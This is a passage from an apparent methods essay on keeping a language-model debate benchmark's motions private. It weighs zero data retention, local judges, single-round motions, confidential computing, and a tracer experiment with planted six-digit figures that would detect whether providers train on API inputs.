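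If a model improves on a test that was previously sent to it, that is weak evidence that the company trained on the submitted test. Balloccu and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT improved, after updates, on tests that researchers had already sent it. OpenAI might have trained on those conversations, but it was also improving the model in other ways, and the tests were public, so the model could have learned them from another source. To separate these explanations, a tester would need comparable material that the company had never received.

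Balloccu and colleagues doubt that a provider could reliably remove test material from users' conversations. The material arrives surrounded by instructions, and researchers often shorten or alter it, so searching for exact copies would miss much of it. They also argue that such conversations could be more useful for training than ordinary web pages, because they show the model the task as well as the text. Debate prompts have both features, since they surround the motion with instructions and earlier speeches and specify what a good speech should do.

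### Using zero data retention

Zero data retention is the first protection to ask for, because a company can't later read, disclose or train on a copy it didn't keep. API customers who had it were outside the 2025 preservation order. But zero data retention is still a promise, and it has gaps that matter for a debate tournament.

The biggest exception to zero data retention is batch processing, in which a customer submits thousands of requests together, usually at a discount. Batches suit judging very well because no verdict has to wait for another, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes them in zero data retention. OpenAI stores them until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic keeps them for 29 days. Anthropic's API also accepts batches from customers with zero data retention, so the maintainers might not notice that the agreement didn't cover a batch they had sent. Requests typed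 into the test page on Anthropic's developer site aren't covered either.

Conversation and search features can also leave private motions stored on a provider's servers. In the Gemini API, Google's Interactions API stores the state of a conversation by default, so a tester has to switch this off. Google also stores prompts and replies for 30 days whenever a model uses Google Search, and customers can't switch that off while using search. A debate program can avoid both kinds of storage by resending the earlier speeches with each request and leaving search disabled.

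Providers can also withdraw the protection. After written notice, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for a customer with zero data retention, including when it needs to investigate severe risks. The maintainers should therefore check the terms before each round of debates and record them with the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced arrangements that involve storage the customer controls. OpenAI's allows automated safety monitoring under zero data retention. Anthropic's, which it planned to phase in from autumn 2026, lets customers hold the data it keeps for monitoring. These arrangements could help maintainers who want to test the strongest models, but the provider still has to process each motion to produce a speech.

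### Running the judges locally

Maintainers can avoid sending transcripts to judges' providers by running open models as judges on their own computers. Each matchup then takes 20 outside calls instead of 26 and involves at most two model providers instead of five. Across all 595 pairings, this removes the 3,570 calls that reveal the most.

Before using local judges, however, the maintainers should be sure they are good enough. They could have local, commercial and experienced human judges decide the same debates from the public sample. If the local judges agreed with the human judges about as often as the commercial ones did, the maintainers would lose little by switching. If they agreed much less often, the maintainers would need more debates, and so more calls to the debaters' providers.

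Even with local judges, the providers of the debating models still see the motion, and each receives most of its own model's debates. Local judges also need a closed system, because a local program that sends error reports to an outside company could leak a transcript as easily as an API call could.

### Using each motion for one round

If every model debates a motion in the same week and the maintainers then retire the motion, a provider that later trains on the prompts gains no advantage on it, because the models tested were trained before the provider received the prompts. The debates can be repeated during that week, provided that each model stays fixed throughout.

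This approach accepts the rule from Sculley and colleagues that sending a test to a model leaks it. They argue that when researchers can't have both, they should choose results that leaks can't distort over results that others can reproduce. They want procedures that testers can repeat with new tasks, instead of fixed tests that anyone can rerun.

If 200 motions are in use and the 50 oldest are retired every six months, each motion stays in use for two years. That gives a provider plenty of time to train a new model on it and release that model. Retiring all 200 after one round removes this risk, but the main drawback is having to write four times as many new motions. It also leaves no motions shared between rounds to link old and new ratings.

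As a compromise that requires fewer new motions, maintainers can retire only those that a commercial provider has stored, at the end of the round, and keep using those that have gone only to open models on their own machines. Even if each motion is used only once, a developer could still train a model on stock arguments from last year's transcripts.

### Trusted scorers and confidential computing

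If an independent organisation is given the motions and calls the same APIs, the providers still receive the prompts. But the arrangement can help, because a large organisation may be able to negotiate better retention terms, and a single account is easier to audit than several.

It helps much more if the developers give the organisation copies of their models to run on its own computers, because the developers then never receive the motions. But the model is usually a developer's most valuable asset, so few would agree to this for a debate ranking. The maintainers would also have to trust the organisation with everything, including the motions, the transcripts and the scores.

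Confidential computing could reduce how much each party has to trust the others. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and isolated, so that even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read it. A private debate could work as follows:

1. The maintainers and developers agree on a program that runs the debates and releases only the results. An auditor inspects it and records its hash.
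2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and signs a statement containing the program's hash.
3. The maintainers check the signature and the hash, then send the motions in a form that only the protected program can decrypt.
4. The developers make the same check before releasing the keys to their models.
5. The program runs the debates and returns the verdicts, then deletes the transcripts.

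Both debaters and the judge have to run inside the protected system. If one debater ran on an ordinary API, its provider would receive the motion and its opponent's speeches. The signed hash identifies only which program ran, so a program with a hidden line that saved each motion would pass the check if the auditor had missed that line. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware, particularly when they have physical access to the machine.

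Testers can't add confidential computing to an ordinary API themselves, because the developer has to set up the model in the protected system. For most debate tests, local judges and single-round motions are more practical. Confidential computing makes more sense for a large tournament where the developers also want protection from each other.

### A tracer experiment

The maintainers could test whether API inputs reach training by sending different private motions to different providers, then checking which motions each provider's later models have learned. *LeakScale* used a similar comparison, but with models whose training Singh controlled. The maintainers would control only which provider receives each motion.

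The maintainers would first write 500 motions about invented cases such as Ostrel. Each information sheet would include a random six-digit figure that has no bearing on the arguments. They would then divide the motions at random into five sets of 100:

- one for OpenAI's paid API
- one for Anthropic's paid API
- one for Google's paid API
- one for Google's unpaid API, from a country where the terms allow Google to use it
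- one that stays on the maintainers' computers.

In each of the first four sets, the provider's model would debate a copy of itself, with local judges, so that no other provider received the text. Each motion should involve as many calls as in a real tournament, since the maintainers would learn little about the effect of several hundred calls from a test with five. They would then wait for new models whose training data extended past the date of the debates.

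The set of motions sent through Google's unpaid API makes the results easier to interpret. Google's terms allow it to use those prompts. If a later Gemini model shows no trace of them, finding no trace of the paid set is less reassuring, because Google may not have used the unpaid prompts, or the experiment may be unable to detect training when it happens.

The figures are the most sensitive test of whether a new model has seen the information sheets. The maintainers could ask the model for the figure in each case, without giving any options. A model that had never seen the sheets would have almost no chance of guessing a six-digit number, so even two correct answers would be strong evidence that it had seen them. To detect weaker memorisation, the maintainers could offer four figures for each case. A model that guessed would get about 25 of 100 right, and the test would reliably detect a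 model whose true accuracy was about 38%.

Debates on the motions are much less sensitive, since sets of 100 would reliably detect only win-rate gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. They would still be worth running, because a model could retain useful arguments without retaining the figures.

The pattern of results would help locate a leak:

| Figures that a later model knows | Likely explanation |
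|---|---|
| Only those sent to its own provider's paid API | The provider trained on paid API inputs |
| Only those sent to Google's unpaid API | Google trained on free inputs, as its terms allow |
| Those sent only to another provider | The companies shared data, or the set leaked elsewhere |
| Those that stayed with the maintainers | The maintainers' own files leaked |

If the maintainers normally use a routing service, they could send half of each set of motions through it and the other half directly. Signs of memorisation in only the routed half would suggest that the leak came from the routing service.

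The experiment could miss several kinds of training. A developer might have a language model rewrite the transcripts, which could remove the figures and keep the arguments. The developer might also use the verdicts to train a model to debate better in general. That model would probably improve on all five sets, so comparing them would not reveal the training. The experiment also could not detect that a company had stored a motion for years or that an employee had read it, unless the text later reached training.

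A clean result would also apply only to the models and account types in the test. If a model recalled none of the 100 figures, its true recall rate could still be as high as about 3%. The next model might also have different training data. Each check also uses up some of the material, because asking a new Gemini model about the Anthropic set means sending part of that set to Google. So the maintainers should test each generation of models on only some of the motions in each set and save the rest for the next generation.
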